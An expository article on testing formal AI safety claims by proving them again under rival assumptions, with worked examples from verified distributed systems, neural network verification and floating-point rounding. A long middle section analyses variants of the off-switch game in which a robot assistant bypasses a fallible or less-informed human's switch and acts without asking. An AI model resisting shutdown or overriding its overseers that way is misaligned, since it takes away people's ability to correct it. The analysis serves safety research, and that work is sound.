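# Cross-checking formal safety claims by proving them under rival modeling assumptions

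## What a formal safety claim says and what it takes for granted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a computer system can and cannot do. The best-known verified programs include seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). Some researchers want to apply the method to AI systems, because testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Such work produces a formal safety claim, which is a theorem that a mathematical model of a system satisfies a stated safety property.

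The theorem is about the model, so the real system can be unsafe even if the proof is correct. One way to look for such failures is to try to prove the same claim in a second model built on different assumptions.

A formal safety claim has three parts. The model is the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings ("model" here does not mean a trained neural network). The specification is the mathematical statement of what counts as safe. The proof shows that everything the model permits meets the specification.

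A warehouse robot must not hit a wall. The model gives it a speed *v* of 2 metres per second, a delay *t* of half a second before the brakes respond, and a braking deceleration *b* of 2 metres per second squared. The specification requires the distance to the wall to stay above zero. During the delay the robot covers *vt* = 1 metre, and while braking it covers *v*²/2*b* = 1 metre more, so a robot that always triggers its brakes more than 2 metres from the wall never touches it. This theorem is true and its proof is complete, but on a wet floor that halves the deceleration, the robot needs 3 metres to stop and the theorem no longer guarantees that it will avoid the wall.

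### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same structure for advanced AI. A "world model" describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, and a "safety specification" describes which effects are acceptable. A "verifier" produces an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be absolute, or it can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

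The definition includes a world model because most safety concerns are about outcomes, and a proof without one can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. One of the paper's more tractable examples is a language model that translates programs from C into Rust, a language designed to rule out common memory errors. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of listed classes of security flaw. The world model consists of limits on the inputs the program will receive and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. For a household robot, the world model has to cover the layouts of people's homes, and for a medical adviser it has to cover the human body. Under the definition, the world model should include every future effect that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. Critics doubt that anyone can build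 such a model for the dangers that matter most.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has run the Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024, with £59 million in backing according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The original plan was to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems because general-purpose ones were improving so fast that many of the needed abilities would probably arrive anyway. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as rewritten in May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper now looks less likely. The £18 million set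 aside for training has gone into tools for modelling and proof, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The wider research community is also still meeting, and Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, announced a talk on formal guarantees for frontier AI.

Ammann also observes that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the things people still have to take on trust are reduced to the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that humans will need to audit these carefully.

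### Three ways a claim can mislead

The proof may contain an error. In the robot example, somebody might forget the metre that the robot covers before the brakes respond. Such mistakes are easy to make in long proofs on paper. With machine checking, the author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. If the program works correctly, it eliminates this source of error. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the program can be as short as a few hundred lines of human-written code, so nobody has to understand the proof, or even the system, to know that the proof is valid.

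The specification may be wrong. A robot that provably never touches a wall may still run into a person if the specification doesn't mention people. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a hypothetical AI tool that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Checking that proof by machine would not reveal the problem, because the machine checks the proof only against the formal statement. The risk grows when software writes the specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying agents built from language models, found that automatic translation from English into formal language tends to produce grammatical statements that often have the wrong meaning, so verification based on them risks false assurance.

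The model may also not fit the system, as on the wet floor. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had taken for granted. Even a small modeling error can greatly weaken a guarantee over a long run. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 percent after 100 steps but only 37 percent after 1,000, even though the proof is equally valid in both cases.

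Errors in the specification and errors in the model need different remedies. Checking a specification means asking what people want, while checking a model means examining the system.

### What went wrong in three verified systems

Direct evidence on how often each kind of error occurs in practice comes from ordinary software, not AI. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose builders had supplied machine-checked proofs. A distributed system is a group of computers that keep shared data consistent by exchanging messages, even when some of the machines crash. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are hard to implement correctly. IronFleet and Verdi each implement a protocol that makes a group of servers behave like a single machine. Chapar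 implements a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, under which nobody should see an effect without being able to see its cause.

The researchers read the code and documentation, wrote down the assumptions they found, and turned them into guesses about where something might break. They ran the servers while a separate program duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and returned false error codes. Whenever they found a bug in one system they looked for it in the other two, and they also looked for bugs already known from unverified software. They searched specifically for protocol errors, and spent more than eight months on it. This is where the 16 bugs lay:

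| Place | Bugs | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proved protocols | 0 | |
| Shim layer (code joining the proved part to the network, disk and operating system) | 11 | The surroundings did not behave as the proof assumed |
| Specification | 2 | The formal statement was weaker than users would expect |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools failed to run, or reported success wrongly |

One of the shim-layer bugs shows how a system can fail even though its proof is valid. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. In the researchers' test, one client stored a first value and then replaced it with a request. A second client read the request and stored a reply. The network then delivered the first client's original message again, and the server restored the old value. A third client could then see the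 reply but not the request that had prompted it, which violates causal consistency.

Another bug was in code generated from a verified source. When one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server called a function that used up its stack memory and crashed. The proof did not account for memory. Of the 11 shim-layer bugs, 9 made servers crash or hang, which is serious in systems meant to stay available. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no shim-layer bugs.

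The specification bugs were less visible. IronFleet's servers discarded duplicate requests so that a command sent twice would not be carried out twice, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and had not understood the guarantee to include this property. That reply rather supports the researchers' point, since two groups of experts had read the same formal statement and expected different things from it. In Chapar, a test program meant to catch violations checked a condition it had already established, so the check could never fail.

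The tool bugs limit what machine checking can guarantee. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on starting. The script that read the prover's output also had a bug, which made it report the crash as a success. As a result, any program passed, including one that asserted a falsehood. None of the critical bugs were in the parts of the tools that reason about proofs. Machine checking therefore does remove errors of proof, but someone has to confirm that the check ran.

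Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and nobody can count the bugs that the search missed. Still, it is striking that none of the 16 were in the protocols. In a sample of 555 bugs reported over one year in four widely used unverified systems, the researchers found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and do much more. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by the software-testing company Antithesis, reports a similar pattern in implementations of Raft, the protocol used in Verdi. It says that a formal specification of the design helps a great deal, but that the finished code is only as reliable as its implementors' assumptions.

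### Proving the claim again from different assumptions

Fonseca and colleagues cite redundancy to explain why no bugs were found in the protocols. A proved component can violate its proved property only if its developers make one mistake in the code and another in the specification or the tools that hides the first. The assumptions about the network, the disk and the memory had no such second check, so one wrong assumption was enough to cause a violation.

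A second proof can supply some of the missing redundancy. Suppose Chapar's designers had tried to prove causal consistency in a model whose network may duplicate messages. The attempt would have failed, and the sequence with the reply and the vanished request would have been a counterexample, which is a case the model permits but in which the safety property fails. A rival model is one that replaces at least one assumption of the original with an incompatible one. It protects only against errors in the assumptions it changes. Proofs in two models of Verdi with different networks but unlimited memory would have agreed, and neither would have revealed the crash. Unlimited memory would have been a shared assumption, meaning one that all the compared models make.

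The idea of comparing models in this way comes from biology. In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins was concerned that every usable model of a population contains simplifications known to be false, so a result might reflect the simplifications and not the population. In a passage quoted in *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021), he proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to similar results, the result is "robust", meaning that it depends relatively little on the details of any one model. Levins summed this up in a famous phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies."

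The standard example concerns predators and prey. In the Lotka–Volterra model, prey numbers *V* and predator numbers *P* change over time as follows:

d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*
d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*

Here *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* the death rate of the predators, *a* the rate at which predators attack, and *b* their efficiency in turning prey into offspring. Setting both lines to zero gives the balance point *V* = *m*/(*ab*) and *P* = *r*/*a*. A poison that harms both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so it leaves more prey and fewer predators, which most people would not guess. The model falsely assumes that prey multiply without limit when there are no predators. If the habitat can support at most *K* prey, the growth term is multiplied by (1 − *V*/*K*). The balance point for prey stays at *m*/(*ab*), and the one for predators becomes (*r*/*a*)(1 − *m*/(*abK*)). As long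 as both species survive, the poison still leaves more prey and fewer predators, so the result does not depend on unlimited growth. Philosophers still dispute whether this kind of agreement is evidence about real animals or only about the models.

For AI systems, rival models often differ over one of three basic choices.

A discrete model lets quantities take only separate values, like the heights of stairs, and often lets time advance in steps. A continuous model lets quantities vary without gaps, like height along a ramp.

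A probabilistic model assigns a probability to each possible outcome, so a claim proved in it typically limits how likely harm is. A worst-case model specifies only which outcomes are possible, and the claim has to hold for all of them, including any that an adversary would pick. Allowing 40 minutes for a drive that usually takes 30 is probabilistic reasoning, whereas worst-case reasoning would mean allowing for every possible road closure.

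A finite claim holds after a stated number of steps, samples or seconds, while an asymptotic claim describes what happens as that number grows without limit. For example, the share of heads in tosses of a fair coin approaches one half in the long run, but ten tosses give seven or more heads about 17 percent of the time.

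## Stating the claim and choosing a rival model

To prove a safety claim a second time, the checker first writes it out with every quantifier, meaning every "for all" and "there is" that fixes which cases it covers. The checker then lists the assumptions the proof uses and marks the most doubtful ones. Replacing one of the marked assumptions gives a rival model, and the checker restates the claim in that model before trying to prove or refute it.

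A small game about a robot with an off switch makes a good example, because several researchers have replaced its assumptions one at a time.

### Writing out the claim

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which this reason disappears. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth some amount *U* to a human. *U* is positive if the action would help her and negative if it would harm her. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it does not know *U*. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which is worth *U*. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it (worth *U*) or switch the robot off (worth 0).

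Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to a human who always decides correctly, the human will allow the action when it would help and switch the robot off when it would harm. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot does best by deferring.

Informally, the general result is that a robot unsure of human preferences lets people switch it off. More exactly, suppose the human allows the action exactly when *U* is at least 0. Then, for every belief the robot may hold about *U*, deferring has an expected value at least as high as acting or switching off. If the belief gives positive probability to both *U* > 0 and *U* < 0, deferring is strictly better than both. To prove the first part, note that deferring yields the larger of *U* and 0, while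 acting yields *U* and switching off yields 0. Deferring is therefore at least as good for every value of *U*, so it cannot be worse on average.

The claim is stated "for every belief," so a designer would not have to get the robot's beliefs right. Even a robot that is 99 percent sure its action is good does better by deferring. The summary omits the case of a robot that is completely certain the action is good. That robot gains the same by acting as by deferring, and the theorem does not determine which it will choose.

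### Listing the assumptions

The proof assumes that the robot maximises the human's expected value, that the human knows *U*, that she chooses correctly given what she knows, that the robot receives her answer and obeys it, that asking costs nothing, and that the game ends after one round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the human's knowledge and judgement into one condition, which they call a rational policy. Listing them separately is better because a person can reason perfectly and still lack information.

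Software can help list the assumptions in a longer proof. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 89 published algorithms for running language models faster or more cheaply as machine-checked proofs. Each proof is a graph of assumptions, definitions and theorems, with links recording which statement cites which. The project aimed to discover better algorithms and did not address safety, but a cross-check needs the same record of dependencies. When an assumption changes, the software follows the links to every statement that depends on it and proves only those again. In one of the algorithms, speculative sampling, a small network drafts a fixed number of words or word fragments, which a large network then accepts or rejects. A later algorithm dropped the fixed number. The graph for speculative sampling shows that only the claim about efficiency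 depends on this assumption, so replacing it would not test the claim that the output is correct.

Sadalski and colleagues warn that their lists of assumptions are not canonical. The language model determines how an algorithm is split, and a second attempt could produce a different set of assumptions that proves the same result. The researchers have not measured how much the sets vary.

There may also be no single correct list of assumptions. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (2016) notes that one safety property can have several minimal sets of the parts of a system description needed to prove it. For example, a robot might have two brakes, either of which can stop it alone. One proof assumes that the first brake works, and another assumes that the second does. If a checker has only the first proof and supposes that the first brake fails, the proof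 no longer holds, although the robot is still safe.

The assumptions that cause trouble are often unstated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, machines such as self-driving cars whose software senses and acts on the physical world.

Li and colleagues gave each assumption one or more labels. About 54 percent of the labels concerned the mathematical model, such as its form or accuracy, while sensing and perception together accounted for 8.5 percent. Safety guarantees were the most common kind, yet perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind them than of those behind performance guarantees. This is odd, because a car that fails to detect an obstacle cannot reliably avoid it. Papers seldom stated conditions on neural networks, even when the system contained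 one, and tended to treat the network like any other smooth function. Many safety guarantees held only if the system started in a particular region, a condition that a hurried reader could easily miss.

One paper in the survey makes its sensing assumption explicit. Its safety guarantee holds only if at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements are missing. A checker can replace this condition with a harsher one and see whether the guarantee still holds, but can't do that if the assumption that the sensors work is left unstated.

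These percentages describe what researchers write, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that page limits may explain some of the gaps. They labelled the assumptions by hand, and their broadest label may include some that belonged under sensing or neural networks. Even so, a reviewer could reasonably use the survey to order the search, starting with assumptions about the sensors, then whatever a network has learned, then the starting state, and then human behaviour, which was among the rarer labels.

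In the off-switch game, the assumptions about the human are the ones to question. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, observes that relying on people to switch off a dangerous AI works well only if they can judge when to do it and then act on that judgement. They may find the system hard to assess, or may want to keep its benefits.

### Weakening an assumption or replacing it

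A checker can either weaken the chosen assumption or replace it. The warehouse robot's theorem assumed a braking deceleration of exactly 2 metres per second squared. If the checker weakens this to "at least 2", the guarantee still holds, and the new theorem implies the old one because it covers the case of exactly 2. The checker could instead assume a deceleration of exactly 1, for a wet floor. That contradicts the original assumption, and neither theorem would imply the other.

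Weakening an assumption is the better option when it succeeds, because it leaves a single theorem that covers more cases, and nobody has to know which of them is the real one. For example, in their work on the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a human who makes mistakes, but they assumed that the robot's belief follows a bell curve and that the mistakes follow one particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and uses just five statistics to determine what the robot will do for any belief and any pattern of mistakes.

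Often, though, the weaker assumption is too weak to prove anything useful. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes this as a dilemma for anyone who hopes to prove that AI is beneficial. Strong assumptions about how an agent reasons yield interesting guarantees that may not apply to real agents, while weak assumptions apply to more agents but guarantee little. Neth allows that some set of assumptions may be "just right", but doubts that anyone knows enough about future AI to find it.

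Replacing an assumption partly avoids the dilemma, since each model can keep an assumption strong enough to work with. Proving a claim under assumption A and again under assumption B logically proves it under the weaker assumption "A or B", without requiring a single proof that handles both. The two proofs do not cover cases where neither assumption holds. For example, proofs for decelerations of exactly 2 and exactly 1 do not by themselves cover 1.5, although in this simple case a robot with stronger brakes obviously stops sooner. Replacement makes most sense when the two descriptions have no convenient common generalisation, as with a probability distribution and an adversary.

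### How restating can change the claim

On the wet floor the robot needs 3 metres to stop, so the original 2-metre braking rule fails. A checker can prove that a robot braking more than 3 metres from the wall never touches it, but that is a different rule, and the proof doesn't show that the original one is safe in both models. An honest comparison tests the same rule in each model. The 3-metre rule is safe in both, while the 2-metre rule is safe in only one.

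The change can be harder to spot when the new model changes the available options or the definition of success. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lets the robot block or cause its own shutdown. It requires that people can safely switch the robot off, that the robot neither blocks nor forces the shutdown, and that it otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. If a restated claim kept only the ban on blocking, a robot that shut itself down at once would satisfy it.

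An AI can behave the same way in two models for different reasons. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI repeatedly chooses between acting and asking, and the off-switch game is the special case with a single decision and a human who always exercises oversight. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is uncertain what the human wants, whereas the AI in the newer model asks because of the rewards it has learned from. The newer result therefore supports the claim that an AI can have an incentive to defer, but not the claim that uncertainty about human preferences creates that incentive.

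You can catch most of these changes by writing the two claims one above the other, with the quantifiers in the same order, and underlining every term whose definition differs.

### Transfer theorem, separate proof or counterexample

Work on the restated claim can end in three ways. The one that takes the least effort is a transfer theorem, which shows that a property proved in one model also holds in the other. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) use one for networks too large to verify directly. They construct a smaller network such that any property proved of it also holds for the original.

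*Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) sets out the condition for a network with one output. Let *N*(*x*) be the original network's output for input *x*, let *M*(*x*) be the smaller network's output, and suppose the specification requires the output never to exceed a limit *c*. If *N*(*x*) ≤ *M*(*x*) for every permitted input, then proving that *M*(*x*) ≤ *c* also proves that *N*(*x*) ≤ *c*.

A counterexample in the smaller network may not be a counterexample in the original. If the specification limits the output to 10, some input might give 10.4 in the smaller network but 9.7 in the original. Such a counterexample is called "spurious". As the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out, when an approximate method of this kind fails to prove a property, the property may be true or false. The usual remedy, which *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification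 of Neural Networks* (2025) also describes, is to make the approximation more precise, which requires a larger network, and try again until the property is proved or a real counterexample is found.

A safety claim covers every case its model permits, so a proof in one model also holds in any stricter model, meaning one that permits only some of the same cases. A counterexample in the stricter model is also a counterexample in the more permissive one. Neither inference works in reverse. Rival models usually each permit cases that the other rules out, so by default neither proofs nor counterexamples carry over between them.

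A transfer theorem can still exist if the models stay close to each other. If the outputs of two versions of a network never differ by more than 0.1, a proof that one version's output stays below 9.9 shows that the other's stays below 10. Moving a proof from real numbers to computer arithmetic requires a similar margin because computers round numbers.

Without a transfer theorem, the claim needs a separate proof. Levine describes an example involving programs that can read each other's source code. FairBot plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two copies of FairBot cooperate if they can search through proofs of any length. Such a search might never end,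 so a practical version has to stop at proofs of some length *k*. Löb's theorem does not cover that version, so the mathematician Andrew Critch used a bounded form of the theorem. This proves a weaker conclusion, that the two copies are sure to cooperate only when *k* is large enough. Levine lists finding an explicit value of *k* that is large enough as an open problem.

The third possibility is a counterexample in the rival model. The original theorem still holds, since the original model never permitted that case, but the counterexample shows that the claim depends on the replaced assumption. It reveals a danger only if the real system permits the case. Often someone can check this by trying it, as Fonseca and colleagues did when they delivered a message twice to Chapar's servers.

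### A human who makes mistakes

The off-switch game yields a counterexample as soon as the human is fallible enough. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then brings +10 when the action is good and she correctly allows it, and −10 when it is bad and she wrongly allows it:

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

Acting is still worth 2. Deferring is worth the same at *e* = 0.4, and above that the robot does better by bypassing the switch. At *e* = 0.5, the human's choice is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth only 1.

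The threshold is 0.4 because that is the probability that the action is bad. If the robot gives probability *p* to +10, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*). For *p* of at least one half, deferring is better exactly when *e* < 1 − *p*, so the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own plan is. A robot that is 99 percent sure of its plan stops deferring once the human errs more than 1 percent of the time.

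The order of the quantifiers now matters. For every uncertain belief, there is an error rate low enough that the robot still defers, but no error rate above zero guarantees that it defers whatever it believes. The original theorem covered every belief, and it loses that generality once mistakes are allowed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that human error weakens the incentive. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they show that the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

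*σ*² × E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, and *π*′(*U*) is the rate at which that probability rises with *U*. E is the average over the robot's belief, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human responds to what is at stake. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human's interventions were unrelated to *U*. The paper's main human model errs mostly when little is at stake, whereas the human in the calculation above errs equally often when a lot is at stake. Anyone comparing results therefore first has to specify what "the human sometimes errs" means.

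Neth supports the objection with the example of a robot assistant, Rob, who can book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking outright is worth 40 on average. Alice would want the hotel with probability 0.9, in which case it is worth 45 on average, so deferring to a reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability *ε*, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*, and Rob books without asking once *ε* exceeds about 1.2 percent. The threshold is this low because asking avoids an average loss of only 5 in one case out of ten, while a mistaken refusal loses an average of 45. People mishear each other, lie and deceive themselves, so an error rate of 1.2 percent is plausible.

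Neth grants that it is sensible for a robot to overrule a person who is probably mistaken, if the robot's beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not need to specify human preferences correctly, and Neth presumes that specifying the right beliefs about those preferences is just as hard. This seems to be the most serious problem that the rival model raises for the game.

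Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's answer, because a well-known theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows that, under certain assumptions, free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. But deferring to Alice also means giving up the option of booking after she refuses. With *ε* at 2 percent, Rob would book whatever she said, so listening is worth 40 and deferring is worth slightly less.

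Neth also questions Good's assumptions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to know, because the evidence could mislead it. An agent that is not certain it will update its beliefs correctly may also prefer not to know, and exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

### A rational human who lacks information

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the human perfectly rational and replace the assumption that she knows everything relevant. In their main example, she wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code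 is worth the following:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always defers, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agreeing on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an overall average of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and defers only on modern code, while the human answers as before, the payoffs are +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 7/4. No other pair of strategies does as well, so the best assistant sometimes acts without asking the human, even though the human reasons without error and has exactly the same goal.

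The claim had to be restated because, with two partly informed players, the optimum is a pair of strategies. In that form, part of the original result still holds and becomes more general. If the human can see everything relevant that the assistant sees, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant always defers, even if both are ignorant of other things. The same is true if the assistant can first tell her everything it has observed.

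Between the extremes, giving the human more information does not reliably make the assistant more deferential. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always defers if the human sees only the first digit. If she sees the whole number, the optimal assistant runs one type of code without asking. The pair's expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because they can now avoid only the combination that crashes the computer, but this requires the assistant to defer less often. Designers who gave people more information to make an AI more deferential could therefore make it less so.

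The assistant bypasses the human only when that raises their shared payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem, because the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about, and then a higher payoff doesn't guarantee that she is better off.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a later work on AI that accepts correction, calls this the most general version of the off-switch game and builds on it. It also defines the switch as working if the assistant is actually off after it waits and the human answers "off", which the original game took for granted.

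Garber and colleagues keep other assumptions from the original proof, including a shared payoff, a single round and no penalty for asking questions. Earlier work they cite found that the original game's main results require there to be no such penalty. In the first numerical example, deferring was worth 6 and acting was worth 2, so even with an infallible human, the robot does better by acting without asking if the penalty for a question exceeds 4.

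## Discrete versus continuous models

Most proofs about neural networks use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The computers that run the networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, and many of the machines the networks control act only at set intervals. A claim proved in a continuous model may therefore be false of a discrete system, and a claim proved in a discrete model may be false of something that moves continuously, such as an aircraft. An agent's options can also be discrete, such as whether to clean a room, or continuous, such as the probability of cleaning it.

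### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Neural networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number as its leading binary digits and an exponent that gives its scale. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, enough for every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but just above that it skips the odd numbers. So 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, and a computer that evaluates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gets 0. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

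A neuron may add up hundreds or thousands of products, so its output can depend slightly on the order of addition. Parallel hardware may change that order from one run to the next, and another chip or software library may use a different order. A deployed network can therefore behave as several slightly different functions, none of which exactly matches the function in the proof.

These differences can break a simple theorem. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, *x*/(|*x*| + 1), which some networks apply to the output of each neuron, never decreases as *x* grows. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic, where an input of 15 yields 0.9375 but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 yields about 0.93749994. An error in the eighth decimal place is harmless in most uses, but it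 matters for a safety claim if such errors can build up until they change a decision.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated this for image classifiers. A classifier gives every possible label a score and outputs the label with the highest. It is robust at an image *x*, for a radius *ε*, if every image within distance *ε* of *x* gets the same label. Let *m*(*x*) be the margin, meaning the winning label's lead over some other label. A Lipschitz constant *L* limits how fast the margin can change: moving the input by a distance *d* changes the margin by at most *Ld*. So *x* is robust if, for every other label,

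*m*(*x*) > *Lε*

If the margin is 2, *L* is 6 and *ε* is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.8, so the predicted label doesn't change.

A program can make this check in milliseconds. An earlier team built a formally verified checker that avoids rounding by computing in exact fractions, but its proof still assumes that the network computes in real numbers.

*L* has to hold for all possible inputs, so it usually overstates how much the margin changes near any particular image. Murray found that this slack does not always absorb the rounding errors. For each of three networks, a search found 30 certified inputs with a neighbour that the network labels differently when it runs in 32-bit arithmetic. The certifier's theorem therefore does not hold for the networks as they actually run, but the radii in these counterexamples lie between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in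 practice.

At the radii researchers normally use for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search over ordinary test images found no false certificates. The search was not exhaustive, so this is good evidence but not a proof. Murray then repeated the search on deliberately altered versions of the three networks. The alterations made rounding errors much larger but reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The search found 24, 204 and 370 false certificates, the last being 7.9 percent of the certificates issued for that network. In real arithmetic the altered networks are nearly the same as the originals, so a certifier that reasons in real arithmetic cannot tell them apart.

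A sound verifier is a program that never declares a property true when the property is false in the model it analyzes. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier that is sound for the real-number network need not be sound for the network as deployed.

### A separate allowance for rounding

A larger *L* would not repair the certificate. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so when the distance is tiny, no constant multiplied by it will cover the shift. Murray keeps the *L* of the real-number network and bounds the rounding separately. Let *m̂* be the margin that the computer actually produces. Suppose that it differs from *m* by at most *E*₁ at the image *x*, and by at most *E*₂ anywhere within *ε* of *x*. Then for any *x*′ in that range,

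*m̂*(*x*′) ≥ *m*(*x*′) − *E*₂ ≥ *m*(*x*) − *Lε* − *E*₂ ≥ *m̂*(*x*) − *E*₁ − *Lε* − *E*₂

The proof switches from computer arithmetic to real numbers at *x*′, applies *L* in the real numbers, and switches back at *x*. This gives a transfer theorem with a stated margin of error, and the new check is *m̂*(*x*) > *Lε* + *E*₁ + *E*₂. In the example above, the image is still certified only if the rounding bounds *E*₁ and *E*₂ add up to less than 0.2.

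Murray finds the two bounds by following the error through the network layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives, and it adds some of its own in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The calculation must also rule out overflow, where a result is too large for the format, because the usual limits on rounding error do not apply after an overflow.

The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It also certifies fewer images because it requires a larger margin. The table gives the percentage of test cases certified in 32-bit arithmetic at the standard radii. For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used those measurements to tighten its bounds.

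| Task | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Items of clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

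The photographs lose the most certificates because they are large inputs compared with the small change *ε* being certified, which makes the rounding allowance large compared with *Lε*. Network size does not explain the loss, since the network for 62 classes of characters has the same architecture and loses little more than one percentage point. A lost certificate means only that the proof no longer covers that image, not that the network gets it wrong. In 16-bit arithmetic, the check certified nothing.

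Accounting for rounding can change which method is better. In real arithmetic, a rival method, DeepPoly, verified 41.26 percent of the test photographs and Murray's verified 35.95 percent, counting only those the network also labelled correctly. With 32-bit rounding included, DeepPoly's figure fell to 3.00 percent and Murray's to 27.52 percent. DeepPoly adds a rounding allowance at every multiplication, and these allowances compound, whereas Murray's method adds a single allowance to the final margin.

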